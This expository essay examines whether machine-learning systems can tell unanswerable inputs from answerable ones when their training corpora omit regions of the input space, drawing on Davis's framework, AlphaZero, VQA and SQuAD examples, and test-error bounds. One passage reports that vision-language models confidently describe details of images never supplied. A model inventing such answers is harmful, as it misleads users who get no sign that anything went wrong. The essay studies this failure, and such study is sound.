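# Whether a learned system can tell unanswerable inputs from answerable ones when its training corpus omits large regions of the input space

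## Reasonable inputs, accepted inputs and the training corpus

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To build a program that turns speech into text, engineers collect recordings and their transcripts, then run a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the transcripts. A program built this way takes inputs of one fixed form, such as sound recordings, photographs or chess positions, and returns outputs of another. It usually returns an output for every input of the right form, including inputs that have no correct answer and inputs quite unlike the examples used to build it.

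*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move. Suppose someone sets up a chess board with two black kings and asks for White's best move. No game can reach such a board, so the rules define checkmate only for boards with exactly one king on each side. They don't specify whether White must checkmate both kings, checkmate either one, or capture one and checkmate the other. AlphaZero would still return a move, even though there is no best one.

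The question is whether a learned system can tell answerable inputs from unanswerable ones when its training corpus omits large regions of the input space. *Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts* (Davis, 2020) gives AlphaZero as an example. The example is inferred from the program's design, since AlphaZero accepts any placement of pieces and can return only moves.

Ernest Davis is a professor of computer science at New York University who studies knowledge representation and automated commonsense reasoning. His 2020 paper is a commentary on *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan, 2019), a review of research into systems that combine vision and language. Kafle and colleagues pointed out that people can say "I do not know" when they lack information, and that almost no vision-and-language system of the time could. Asked "What color is the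 horse?" about a picture with no horse, a system might answer "brown" with very high confidence. Davis argues that the problem affects machine learning generally, and sets up a small framework to show why.

### Davis's framework

The framework begins with the task and brings in the program later. Write X for the reasonable inputs, the ones that count as proper problems for the task. A relation Q(x, y) holds when y is a good output for the input x. In translation from English to French, Q(x, y) holds when y is a good French rendering of the sentence x, and several different y may qualify. Davis assumes that every reasonable input has at least one good output. Collecting all of these outputs gives the set Y:

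Y = { y : Q(x, y) holds for some x in X }

X, Q and Y describe what people want done, whatever machine they use to do it.

The builders of a learned system then assemble a corpus, C, of example inputs, usually paired with good outputs. Ideally C is a representative sample of X, but Davis writes that the way people construct it often leaves it biased, with large parts of X missing. The builders divide C at random into a training set T and a test set S. They also choose the form of the program, which fixes two more sets. The accepted inputs, I, are everything the program will take, sensible or not. The output space, O, is everything the program can return. I is often far larger than C, while O can match Y or be much larger or much smaller.

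Training on T produces a score, Φ_T(x, y), a number for how well the output y suits the input x. Given any x in I, the program returns the output with the highest score:

f(x) = argmax of Φ_T(x, y) over all y in O

The score Φ_T is a stand-in for Q. Although Q concerns only reasonable inputs, Φ_T gives a number for every accepted input paired with every possible output.

The table shows what the symbols stand for in three of Davis's examples. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to build image classifiers. Davis does not state the output space for speech or the corpus for ImageNet, so those two entries are the most natural interpretation.

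| Task | Reasonable inputs X | Accepted inputs I | Output space O | Corpus C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | everything someone might plausibly say | all sound waveforms | the strings of words the program can write | the speech samples collected |
| Chess | game states that might plausibly come up in a real game | all placements of pieces on a board | all moves | the games the program looked at in training |
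| ImageNet classification | all reasonable images | all arrays of pixels | the ImageNet categories | the labelled ImageNet photographs |

Speech recognition illustrates the difference between the reasonable inputs X and the accepted inputs I. A recording of a slamming door is a waveform, so it belongs to I, but it contains no speech, so it is not in X. A recogniser that can only output words will still transcribe it as words.

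Davis notes that a chessboard allows 13^64 placements, or about 2 × 10^71, because each of the 64 squares can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, six for each colour. Of these, 64 × 63 × 11^62 have exactly one king of each colour, because the kings occupy two squares and each of the other 62 is empty or holds one of the ten other kinds of piece. That is roughly one placement in 1,300, and most of those could never arise in play either. A person who replies "this problem is meaningless" therefore gives a better answer than the strongest chess program for the great majority of the boards in I.

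AlphaZero was trained and tested only on positions from real games, so it was never given a board on which the right response was to decline. According to Silver and colleagues, the program learned from games it played against itself, over 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each. Those games followed the rules, so every position had one king on each side. The developers then tested the program in matches, including 100 games against the leading engine Stockfish, none of which it lost.

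ImageNet shows a different mismatch. A clear photograph of an object that has no ImageNet category is a reasonable input with a good answer, but that answer lies in Y and outside O. The classifier can only return one of its own categories, so its answer will be wrong.

### Training error, test error and overfitting

A distribution assigns a probability to each possible input. In a distribution over spoken English, "good morning" has a much higher probability than any particular sentence about glaciers. A random sample is a set of inputs drawn independently, each with the probability that the distribution gives it. Every procedure for building a corpus has a distribution, even if nobody writes it down, and this may differ from the distribution of inputs that users later supply.

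Training adjusts the program's parameters to reduce a numerical penalty, called the loss, on the examples in T. AlphaZero's loss for one position is

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's prediction of the game's result, and z is the actual result, scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The vector p holds the network's move probabilities, and π holds the move probabilities from a longer search through possible continuations. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's. The last term penalises large values of the parameters θ, and the constant c sets how strongly. The first two terms are computed only on positions that occurred in training, and the last doesn't depend on positions, so a board with two black kings contributes nothing to the total.

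The training error is the share of examples in T on which the finished program's output is wrong. The test error is the same share on S, which the builders kept out of training. The two can differ widely. For example, a speech recogniser could store 10,000 training recordings with their transcripts, return the stored transcript for each of those recordings, and write "hello" for everything else. Its training error would be zero and its test error close to 100 percent. This is an extreme form of overfitting, which means doing well on the training set and worse on fresh examples from the same source.

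Davis notes that testing on a random split of the corpus C can detect overfitting to the training set T but not biases in C. The test set S contains examples that are not in T, but they come from the same corpus, so S has the same gaps. If every input in C has an answer, so does every input in S, and a program that never declines to answer can score perfectly.

### Why such a system always answers

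If a system gives a number to each output in a finite, non-empty set, some output has the highest number (a fixed rule can break ties). So f(x) exists for every x in I, and it belongs to O. The argument uses no fact about x, so it holds for a clear recording, random noise and a board without kings.

The system picks the highest-scoring output however low its score is, so an output that scores 0.02 wins if all the others score 0.01. Many systems also rescale their scores into probabilities that add up to one, which can hide that every output was a poor fit. AlphaZero, for instance, sets the probability of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. If three legal moves remain, at least one must receive a probability of a third or more, whether or not the position makes sense.

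A system can decline only if abstention is one of its outputs, or if its builders add a rule outside the argmax, such as a minimum score below which the program returns nothing. Some chess programs have such an output. Rasmus Althoff, who wrote one, explained in the forum thread *Position Causes Stockfish and Komodo To Crash* (2020) that his engine reports an illegal position as an error and, if the user asks for a move anyway, returns "0000", which stands for no move. The engine does this with a hand-written check rather than a learned one.

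If a system has to learn when to decline, O must include "I don't know", and the system must learn from T to score it highest on the right inputs. Most datasets for visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about an image, once contained only questions that could be answered from the image. Davis explains that a system trained on such a dataset will always output an answer, because an answer was the proper response in every example.

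Modern vision-language models show that the two conditions are separate. They return free text, so they have always been able to output "there is no image here". In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time, without mentioning that an image was missing. When the team added instructions of the kind that evaluators commonly use, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 percent for most models.

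Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the loss. The usual training loss is an average of −log p(answer | question, image) over the training examples. If no example has a blank or mismatched image, the average leaves out the probabilities that the model gives in those cases, so the loss is the same whatever the model does there. This follows from the formula. The team then assumes that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its corpus makes likely for such a question, and so answers about a typical image. Asadi and colleagues' results fit this assumption. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image without supplying any, 200 times for each kind. The diagnoses leaned heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, and images of disease are the ones that people tend to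 collect and ask about.

Davis had noticed the same pattern in cruder systems. When something is wrong with the input, the output often reflects the output space more than the input. In one well-known incident, someone asked Google Translate to translate the word "dog", repeated about twenty times, from Yoruba into English, and got back a passage about the Doomsday Clock and the return of Jesus. Google later fixed that example. In January 2020, Davis asked the program to translate two made-up words into Hebrew, and it returned a phrase meaning "many spy bandits". Both outputs look like language someone might have written, but they are unrelated to the inputs.

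### "Garbage in, garbage out"

Programmers have long answered complaints of this kind by saying that a user who supplies nonsense should expect nonsense back. Davis accepts this answer for AlphaZero. Its developers could be sure that nobody would use the program outside real games and that no real game would produce a board with the wrong number of kings, so time spent on such boards would have been wasted.

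The reply depends on control over the inputs, which can lapse even in chess. Stockfish is free software, and people use it through many interfaces to analyse positions that they type in or set up by hand. For years its developers held that the interface should check those positions. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, the engine might crash on illegal positions, and the protocol linking engines to interfaces had no established way to report such an error. A contributor to the forum thread *Invalid fen* summarised the policy as "Incorrect input => Undefined behaviour". Users kept running into the problem. In March 2026 the developer Tomasz Sobczyk submitted a change to end what he called "these weekly issues", in a note reproduced on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds* page (2026). Stockfish 19 now prints a critical error and stops when it receives a position that fails its checks. In Davis's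 terms, the developers made I smaller but did not reduce it to X, because Sobczyk's test is whether the engine can handle a position correctly, and an illegal position can pass.

Outside games, bad inputs are common. VizWiz is an app that lets blind and visually impaired people photograph something and ask a question about it. In the dataset that researchers built from it, 28 percent of the questions are unanswerable, many because the photograph is poor or the recording started late. A program that stops without explanation on such an input is a nuisance, but Davis argues that returning a plausible answer is much worse because the user has no warning that anything went wrong. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, would be a disaster if it handled correct text perfectly but turned faulty text into random runnable code. Davis sees the same defect in a neural network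 for computing integrals.

The harm can also spread in ways the builders cannot foresee, since a mistranslated passage or a misidentified face may end up on social media or influence someone's decision. Davis imagines a photograph of a tall, thin African-American man shaking hands with a terrorist, and a user who asks what Obama is doing with the terrorist. A system that accepts the premise without checking it would reply that Obama is shaking hands with him, which lends the system's authority to the falsehood.

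A system that knows what information is missing can also try to get it. A robot that cannot see whether a picnicker is barefoot could move its camera, wait for the person to stand up, or ask.

Researchers have mostly used unanswerable questions to test how much a system understands. Davis thinks this is useful but warns against reading too much into the results. A system that correctly declines to answer may have learned a superficial cue that marks the unanswerable questions in its training set. And a system that answers "brown" when asked the colour of a horse that isn't there may fully understand horses and colours, and only not know what to do with a question that has no answer, much as schoolchildren guess when they aren't prepared for a trick question.

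## What makes an input unanswerable, and how that differs from being unfamiliar

Whether a question can be answered depends on what information the answerer has. *Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts* illustrates this with a photograph of a picnic and the question of whether the leftmost woman is barefoot. Her feet are out of sight, so someone who has only the photograph can't tell, although anyone at the picnic could look. A system that replies "yes" might be right, but only by luck, because the photograph could look the same if she were wearing shoes.

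This suggests a definition. Take every situation that fits both the evidence and the answerer's existing knowledge, and call the set of these situations W. Let L be the answer language, meaning the set of answers that the task allows, without replies such as "I can't tell". Write Q_w(x, y) when y is a good output for the input x in situation w. Then

x is answerable if there is some y in L such that Q_w(x, y) holds for every w in W

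and otherwise x is unanswerable. New evidence or knowledge removes situations from W, and a richer language adds outputs to L. Either change can make an unanswerable input answerable, and neither can do the reverse.

### Evidence, knowledge and language

Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022), in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, took questions that a large database of facts could answer, then deleted parts of the database without changing the questions. Once they had deleted the fact that a certain researcher works at Stanford, a question that depended on it became unanswerable. A question with several answers stayed answerable until the deletions had removed support for all of them.

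Whether a question is answerable also depends on what the answerer knows. Suppose a text mentions that Union forces met a Confederate army at the Battle of Olustee, and someone asks which war the battle belonged to. Davis expects many American readers to know. Fewer of them could name the war from a sentence about the commanders at the Battle of the White Mountain, though Czech readers might do better. Both texts give the same kind of information, so the difference comes from what readers already know.

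Whoever sets a task must therefore decide whether outside knowledge counts. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that includes deliberately unanswerable questions, the answer must come from the paragraph given with the question. One paragraph mentions a 2011 finding that a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death, but it does not name the bacterium's discoverer. The question "Who discovered Y. pestis?" is therefore unanswerable, even for a reader who knows that it was Alexandre Yersin.

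Whether a question is answerable can depend on the answer language. The integral of sin(sin(x)) exists, but no formula built from arithmetic, exponentials, trigonometric functions and their inverses expresses it. Finding the integral is therefore unanswerable if the answer must be such a formula, called an elementary function. It is answerable if a numerical method will do, because a computer can calculate the integral over any interval to any desired accuracy.

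A question can also be unanswerable because the available language cannot express it. Patidar and colleagues use the label "no knowledge" when the database lacks the vocabulary for the query, for example because it has no relation for where an institution is located. They use "no answer" when a system can write a valid database query but the query returns nothing.

### Four kinds of unanswerable input

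Davis sorts unanswerable questions about images into thirteen categories. The SQuAD 2.0 paper sorts a sample of its own unanswerable questions into six, plus a seventh for questions that turned out to be answerable. The definition above reduces the unanswerable categories to three kinds and adds a fourth, for answers that the language cannot express.

| Kind | Why no output works | Example | A good response |
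| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | The answer varies among the situations that fit the evidence | "Is the woman in the center wearing lipstick?" | "I can't tell from this picture." |
| False premise | The question assumes something that the evidence rules out | "What color is the horse?", when there is no horse | "There's no horse in the picture." |
| Answer outside the output space | A correct answer exists, but the system has no way to express it | The integral of sin(sin(x)) | "No elementary formula exists." |
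| Meaningless input | Nothing would count as a correct answer | "What color are the margialigoelntest farbitlangefs?" | "What are you talking about?" |

Eight of Davis's thirteen categories involve missing information. The detail may be too small to see, hidden behind something, or outside the frame. A distance may be impossible to judge. The photograph may happen not to show what people are eating, or the question may be about something hardly any photograph could show, such as whether a woman has perfect pitch. Davis recommends answering "I don't think it's possible to tell" in such cases, but "I can't judge" when someone else might be able to, as a botanist might identify a tree from its trunk. For a blurred photograph, the best reply is that there is a problem with the picture, so that the user can take another.

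"I can't tell" would be a bad reply to the question about the horse, because it suggests that the picture contains a horse whose colour is hard to make out, when it contains no horse. Davis prefers a reply that denies the premise and, where possible, clears up the confusion behind it. For example, if someone asks what colour a woman's boots are, a helpful answer is that she is wearing black sandals.

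Davis places all six of the SQuAD 2.0 categories under false premises, which seems too broad. One question, which asks after which battle Union forces left Jacksonville for good, does have a false premise, because the passage says they returned and held the city for the rest of the war. But the question about who discovered *Y. pestis* assumes only that somebody did, which is true, and the passage just doesn't name the person. Another question asks for the sea-level projection in the fourth report of a series. That report exists and contains a projection, but the passage gives only the third report's figure. The last two questions come from categories that make up 24 and 21 percent of the sample, so if they are typical, nearly half the questions in the sample have no false premise and are unanswerable because the passage lacks the information.

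None of the thirteen image categories involves an answer outside the output space, because ordinary language can express the answer to almost any question about a picture. This problem arises when the outputs are restricted, as with ImageNet's fixed list of labels.

The boundaries around meaningless input are less clear. Davis's example of nonsense is "What did the rug eat for lunch?", but someone could treat it as a question with a false premise and reply that rugs don't eat. Davis also recommends a puzzled reply to someone who shows a picture of a picnic and asks for the capital of Alaska. That question has an answer if general knowledge counts, and "Juneau" might be more useful than a puzzled reply.

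### Which kinds occur in practice

The mix of unanswerable questions depends heavily on who asks them and what they can see. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019) collected 1,750 questions about 35 mobile apps. They showed paid participants each app's name, description and screenshots, but not its privacy policy, and invited them to ask an imaginary assistant anything about privacy. Seven people with legal training then looked for answers in the policies. Legal experts also examined why 573 of the questions had none.

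The study reports its percentages in nested steps. As shares of all 573 questions, they come to roughly these:

| Reason | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Other policies answer this sort of question, but this one does not | 31% |
| The question concerns privacy but falls outside what a policy covers, such as past breaches | 32% |
| The question is about something else, such as how much storage the app needs | 16% |
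| The question is vague or ambiguous | 15% |
| The question is incomprehensible | 4% |
| The question is reasonable, but policies rarely discuss the matter | 1% |

Ravichander and colleagues argue that a system might need to treat unanswerable questions differently depending on why they can't be answered. A vague question needs a follow-up question, and a question about storage should be directed to the app's technical details. If the policy doesn't mention something that other policies cover, the user probably wants to know about the omission.

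The team also trained a classifier to predict from a question's wording alone whether it had an answer, and it was right 81 percent of the time. Calling every question unanswerable scored about 25 percent on the same test, so calling every question answerable would have scored about 75. The small gain is unsurprising, because you can't tell from a question's wording whether a particular policy answers it.

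Experts sometimes disagreed about whether the policy contained an answer, even when they had it in front of them. When asked who is allowed to use an app, most declined to answer, but others cited a sentence that excluded children under 13. Strictly, that sentence doesn't establish who may use the app, though it is useful to a parent. The definition above requires an answer that is correct in every situation that fits the evidence. In practice, people often accept a partial or very probable answer, and they differ on how complete or probable it must be.

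Ravichander and colleagues then examined 100 unanswerable search-engine queries from another dataset, which paired each query with a Wikipedia page. In 42 cases the page lacked the answer. Another 20 weren't questions, such as a search for a Mariah Carey tour. Only two had a false premise, but the dataset's annotators had already removed questions whose premises were clearly false. SQuAD 2.0 has a very different mix of unanswerable questions because its writers saw the paragraph and set out to write questions it couldn't answer. A system's success on one of these datasets is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on the others.

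### Unanswerable and unfamiliar inputs

An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input is unlike the training examples. Familiarity depends on the training set T, while answerability depends on W and L. If engineers add line drawings to a training set of photographs, a drawing of a horse becomes familiar, but the right answer to a question about it stays the same. Familiarity and answerability are harder to separate when a system gets its background knowledge from its training, as a language model does. Defining W by what a competent person would know, regardless of what the system has learned, keeps them separate.

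The table shows all four combinations for a system that learned to answer questions about images only from photographs with answerable questions.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Answerable** | A photograph of a brown horse, with "What colour is the horse?" | A line drawing of a horse, with "What animal is this?" |
| **Unanswerable** | A photograph of a woman in black sandals, with "What colour are the boots?" | A photograph of a picnic, with a question about farbitlangefs |

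A system cannot reliably identify unanswerable inputs by measuring how far they lie from its training examples, because some answerable inputs are unfamiliar and some unanswerable ones are familiar. If it declines only inputs beyond a certain distance, it will refuse to name the animal in the line drawing, which a small child could do, but will give a colour for the boots. A stricter limit makes it refuse more drawings, and a looser one makes it answer more nonsensical inputs, while the question about the boots may pass either way.

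A corpus that omits large parts of the reasonable inputs makes this worse. Many answerable inputs are then unfamiliar, and the corpus has no examples from the omitted parts to show which inputs there have answers.

Davis would have a system respond to an unanswerable question by saying that the question is meaningless or that it's impossible to tell. If the input is too unlike the training set for the system's scores to be reliable, the system should instead say "I don't know". A system that cannot interpret line drawings can truthfully say "I don't know" about the horse, but "it's impossible to tell" would be false.

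In experiments by Patidar and colleagues, unanswerable questions were harder to handle when they resembled answerable ones. The researchers tested three systems that turn questions into database queries, after training them on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable test questions depended on deleted parts of the database that had not come up in the unanswerable training questions. The researchers divided these into questions that shared no types or relations with the answerable training questions and questions that shared at least one. The system RnG-KBQA, with a minimum score for accepting a query, handled 86.7 percent of the wholly unfamiliar questions correctly and 71 percent of the partly familiar ones. The other two systems also did better on the wholly unfamiliar questions. In the researchers' view, the systems often treated partly familiar questions as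 answerable because the familiar parts had appeared in answerable training questions.

In one error, a question-answering system was asked which football leagues belonged to the same league system as the Highland Football League, after researchers had deleted the database relation that linked leagues to league systems. It substituted a similar relation and looked for leagues that played the same sport. Only one of its 152 answers was among the seven correct answers in the original database.

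When the team added minimum scores to prevent such errors, the systems wrongly rejected some answerable questions. Training on unanswerable questions, another way to prevent the errors, made the systems wrongly reject some answerable questions that involved relations absent from the training set.

Familiarity also depends on how one measures similarity. A chessboard with two black kings may differ from a position in AlphaZero's training games on only one square, so it is very familiar if one counts changed squares, but unlike every position in those games if one counts kings. Recognizing that the number of kings matters more than the position of a pawn requires some knowledge of the rules of chess.

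### Where the reasonable inputs end

Davis assumes that every input in X, the set of reasonable inputs, has at least one good output. In this framework, the unanswerable inputs are those in I, the set of accepted inputs, but outside X. For visual question answering, Davis defines X as high-quality images paired with answerable questions, which excludes the question about the missing horse.

The integration example follows a different rule. There X contains all elementary functions, although most complicated ones have no elementary integral. The function sin(sin(x)) is therefore a reasonable input, yet Davis still discusses its integral as a case of unanswerability. Davis adds the statement that the integral is non-elementary to Y, the set of good outputs, so that every function in X has a good output. This statement is the correct answer for sin(sin(x)), but a neural network that can only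 return formulas cannot give it, just as an ImageNet classifier cannot correctly label an object outside its categories.

Adding outputs to Y can make more inputs answerable. If Y includes "there is no horse in the picture", the question about the horse has a good output and can join X. If Y also includes "it's impossible to tell" and "this is meaningless", every accepted input has a good output, so X can grow to equal I, leaving no unanswerable inputs. Which inputs fall outside X therefore depends on which answers Y permits.

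Davis justifies the choice in the integration example on the grounds that functions with elementary integrals are not a natural class in mathematics. People who need an integral start with a function and find out later whether its integral is elementary. But the same reasoning applies to blind people who use VizWiz. They often can't know beforehand whether a photograph shows what they are asking about, so their unanswerable questions belong in X as well. It makes sense to leave unanswerable inputs out of X only when something keeps them from reaching the system, as the rules do in chess.

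The difficulty disappears if the builders decide separately which inputs people will reasonably bring and which outputs count as answers. The framework then has to drop the assumption that every reasonable input has a good output. This allows sin(sin(x)) to be a reasonable input that is unanswerable in the language of elementary functions. Separating the choices also prevents builders from raising a program's success rate by declaring its failures unreasonable.

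Adding "the integral is non-elementary" to the outputs still leaves the system with the hard task of determining when that is true. The statement is a mathematical claim, and it would be false for 2x, whose integral is x² plus a constant. "I don't know" describes only the state of the system, so it can be true even for 2x, although it would be a disappointing reply.

### How to know that thinking harder will not help

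Davis recounts an exchange attributed to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, but cannot remember where he came across it and has found no other record of it. A asks B whether the President is sitting or standing right now. B has no idea, and A tells B to think harder. B knows that thinking harder won't help, but it isn't easy to explain how B knows this.

B may at first be just as ignorant of whether 7,387 is prime, but a few minutes of division will show that it is 83 × 89.

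The definition of unanswerability explains part of the difference. B can describe the President as sitting or as standing, and both descriptions fit everything B knows. If both are possible, no valid reasoning from B's knowledge can decide between them. B can also say that 7,387 might or might not be prime, but one of those alternatives is impossible, and further thought would show which. So to conclude that a question is unanswerable, B needs a reason to believe that both alternatives are possible, beyond not having found a contradiction yet.

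In the President's case, B has such a reason. People sit down and stand up many times a day, and B could learn the President's present posture only by seeing it or hearing a report. B must also be confident of not having forgotten something relevant, such as a televised speech happening now. People usually judge this quickly and well, but the rule they follow would be hard to write down.

For photographs, the rules of vision can explain why a question is unanswerable. In papers from 1988 and 1989, Davis developed a logical theory that uses possible situations to describe what an observer can't learn because an object is hidden or the observer's sight is not sharp enough. In principle, a system with such a theory could work out that no amount of study will reveal the feet of the woman at the picnic. For integration, the explanation has to come from a proof. Trying every textbook method on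 sin(sin(x)) shows only that those methods fail, not that its integral has no elementary formula.

Some exams test this skill. The GMAT, a business school entrance exam, has "data sufficiency" problems, in which students decide whether the given facts are enough to answer a question. The equation x + y = 10, for instance, isn't enough to determine x, which could be 3 or 4. The SAT, a college entrance exam, once included similar problems but dropped them because they were too easy to coach for. Students who do well on such problems may therefore have learned tricks for that type of question.

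A model that can explain why a question has no answer may still fail to notice that it has none. In *Can NLP Models 'Identify', 'Distinguish', and 'Justify' Questions*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested older language models on several kinds of questions, including ones that were ambiguous, lacked necessary details or asked about future events. GPT-3, released in 2020, often failed to identify the questions without a definitive answer, but when told that a question had none and asked why, it could give a reasonable explanation.

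## How a corpus omits regions, and why a held-out test cannot show it

A learned system gets most of its evidence about a task from its corpus, so its behaviour depends on what the corpus leaves out. Suppose people with Scottish accents will make up a fifth of a speech recogniser's users but supply only 2 percent of the recordings in its corpus. The builders can make up for this under-representation by counting each Scottish recording ten times, but they can't do so if the corpus has no Scottish recordings. Scottish speech is then an omitted region, a part of the reasonable inputs from which the corpus-building procedure never draws an example.

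### Why reweighting cannot fill a gap

Write p_X(x) for the probability that a user brings the reasonable input x, and p_C(x) for the probability that the corpus-building procedure draws it. Let e(x) be 1 if the program gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The error rate that users experience is then

Σ p_X(x) · e(x) = Σ p_C(x) · [p_X(x) / p_C(x)] · e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the corpus, with each example weighted by p_X(x)/p_C(x). In the first version of the speech example, a Scottish recording has weight 0.20/0.02 = 10, and any other recording has weight 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82.

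The equation holds only if p_C(x) is above zero wherever p_X(x) is, a condition that statisticians call overlap. In an omitted region, p_C(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. If the builders average over the recordings they have, they get the error rate for everyone except the Scottish users, with no sign that anyone is missing.

Even where overlap holds, reweighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few recordings. A test set of 5,000 recordings would include only about 100 Scottish ones, and a mistake on one of them would move the estimate as much as twelve mistakes on other recordings. Reweighting also requires the builders to know that a fifth of their users are Scottish, which they can't learn from the corpus.

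### How regions go missing

Builders need correct answers to train on, so they tend to keep the problems that somebody has solved. del Río and England (2024), in *Lessons on Datasets and Paradigms in Machine Learning for Symbolic Computation*, timed a standard program on 5,942 algebra problems under six settings, in order to train a system to pick the fastest setting. They discarded the 343 problems that took more than 60 seconds under every setting, which left 5,599. The discarded problems were the slowest ones, and people who work with such problems would presumably like help with those too.

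Another way to get problems with known answers is to start from the answers. Differentiation is mechanical, so anyone can write down a formula, differentiate it, and have an integration problem with its solution. Every problem made this way has an elementary integral, so a function without one, such as sin(sin(x)), will never appear, even in a corpus of a billion examples.

A corpus can also omit regions because some data is easier to collect. Most datasets for visual question answering pair good photographs from websites with questions that paid workers or software made up. In *Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts*, Davis reports finding no dataset of questions that sighted people ask about pictures in everyday life. Such people would mostly ask about things they couldn't see, such as who the picnickers are and how they know each other. A dataset of made-up questions may therefore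 contain few of the questions that people have.

Finally, builders often drop items on which annotators disagree, because it's hard to score a system against a disputed answer. Davis suspects that dropping these items keeps out questions that depend on background knowledge, such as which war a battle belonged to. The practice would also remove borderline cases of answerability, like the privacy questions that divided the legal experts. ImageNet's builders showed each candidate photograph to several people and kept it only if a convincing majority agreed that it matched its label.

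### What a held-out test measures

A held-out test gives a strong guarantee about a narrow question. Let R_C be the program's true error rate on the distribution that produced the corpus, and let R̂ be the error rate on n test items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, states that

P(|R̂ − R_C| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 5,000 test items this is 0.019, so at 95 percent confidence the true error is within about 1.9 percentage points of the measured one. The bound holds for any program, however complicated.

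The bound holds only if the builders fix the program before they measure it, as Schmidt (2025) explains in *Testing for Overfitting*. It doesn't apply to the training error, because training fits the program to those examples, and it stops applying to the test error if the builders keep adjusting the program to improve its test score. The test items must also be independent draws from the distribution that the builders care about. When test error is much higher than training error, Schmidt notes, the cause may be an unlucky sample, overfitting, or a test set from a different distribution. Splitting one corpus at random rules out the last cause because both sets come from the same distribution, which is why, as Davis noted, the test can detect overfitting but not biases in the corpus.

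To see how much this can matter, suppose the corpus covers a share q of the reasonable inputs, weighted by how often they come up. Let R_in be the error rate on the covered part and R_out the error rate on the rest. The total error rate is

R = q · R_in + (1 − q) · R_out

Suppose also that the covered inputs appear in the corpus in the right proportions, so that R_in equals R_C. If q is 0.6 and R_in is 1 percent, the total error is 0.6 percent plus 0.4 times R_out. The total could be anywhere from 0.6 to 40.6 percent, and the test gives no information about where in that range it falls. Five million test items would be enough to estimate R_in to within 0.06 percentage points, but the range would still be 40 points wide. Even if the corpus covers 95 percent of the reasonable inputs, the total could be anywhere from 0.95 to 5.95 percent. In practice, the builders seldom know q either.

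The top of the range is a realistic possibility when the omitted inputs have no answers, because a system that always answers gets all of them wrong, however well it scores on the rest.

### Two worlds with the same corpus

Analyzing the corpus alone cannot reveal how accurate a system is on inputs the corpus omits. Suppose an app that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous is trained and tested only on European species. Suppose also that there are two worlds with identical European mushrooms, but every species from elsewhere that is edible in one world is poisonous in the other. The builders would collect the same corpus in both worlds, train the same app and get the same test score. But whatever label the app gives a mushroom from outside Europe, it is right in one world and wrong in the other. If its error rate on those mushrooms is 10 percent in one world, it is 90 percent in the other.

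The same reasoning applies to any two tasks that agree on the covered region and share no good outputs elsewhere. A program's error rates on the omitted region for the two tasks add up to at least 100 percent, so no method that uses only the corpus can guarantee a rate below 50 percent on both. Likewise, a program trained on the corpus declines omitted inputs equally often whether all of them have answers or none do.

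One objection is that real tasks aren't arbitrary. Every learning method favours some ways of extending a pattern over others, a tendency that researchers call its inductive bias. Many image networks, for example, apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which helps them recognise a horse in a corner where no training photograph had one. Since horses look much the same wherever they stand, this bias often lets a network answer correctly in regions that its corpus omits.

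That is true, and it is compatible with the two-worlds argument, which rules out using the test score as evidence that the inductive bias suits the omitted region. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, point out that many photographs of frogs show swamps. A program that has learned to recognise swamps may do about as well on a random split as one that has learned to recognise frogs, and only a photograph of a frog outside a swamp would distinguish them.

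Bahng and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset. Each example had two features, one that determined its class and one that only happened to match the class throughout the training set. An ordinary network correctly classified only 55 percent of the test examples in which the match no longer held. A second network, trained not to rely on the accidental feature, reached 89 percent. But they had to specify which feature was accidental, and they could not have determined this from the training set alone.

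A program may rely on image artefacts that people cannot see. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on several collections of object photographs. Researchers cut a small, blank-looking patch of background from each photograph and trained classifiers on the patches alone. The classifiers still identified the object more often than chance. The held-out photographs contain the same artefacts, so using them raises a program's score on an ordinary test.

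### Estimating what a sample has missed

Statisticians do have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher in a park records 20 sightings: nine sparrows, six pigeons, two crows, a robin, a wren and a kestrel. Three species appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is

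(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of sightings) = 3/20 = 15 percent

To see why, we can set one of the 20 sightings aside at random and check whether its species appears among the other 19. The probability that it doesn't is 3 in 20, because only the robin, the wren and the kestrel were seen once.

But if the birdwatcher only visits by day, the sightings may never include an owl. After enough visits, every species on the list will have appeared at least twice, and the estimate will fall to zero even though no owl has been seen. The estimate covers only the birds that daytime visits can find. Similarly, the builders of a corpus can use it to judge whether they have collected enough from a source, but not whether the source leaves something out.

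### A biased corpus in computer algebra

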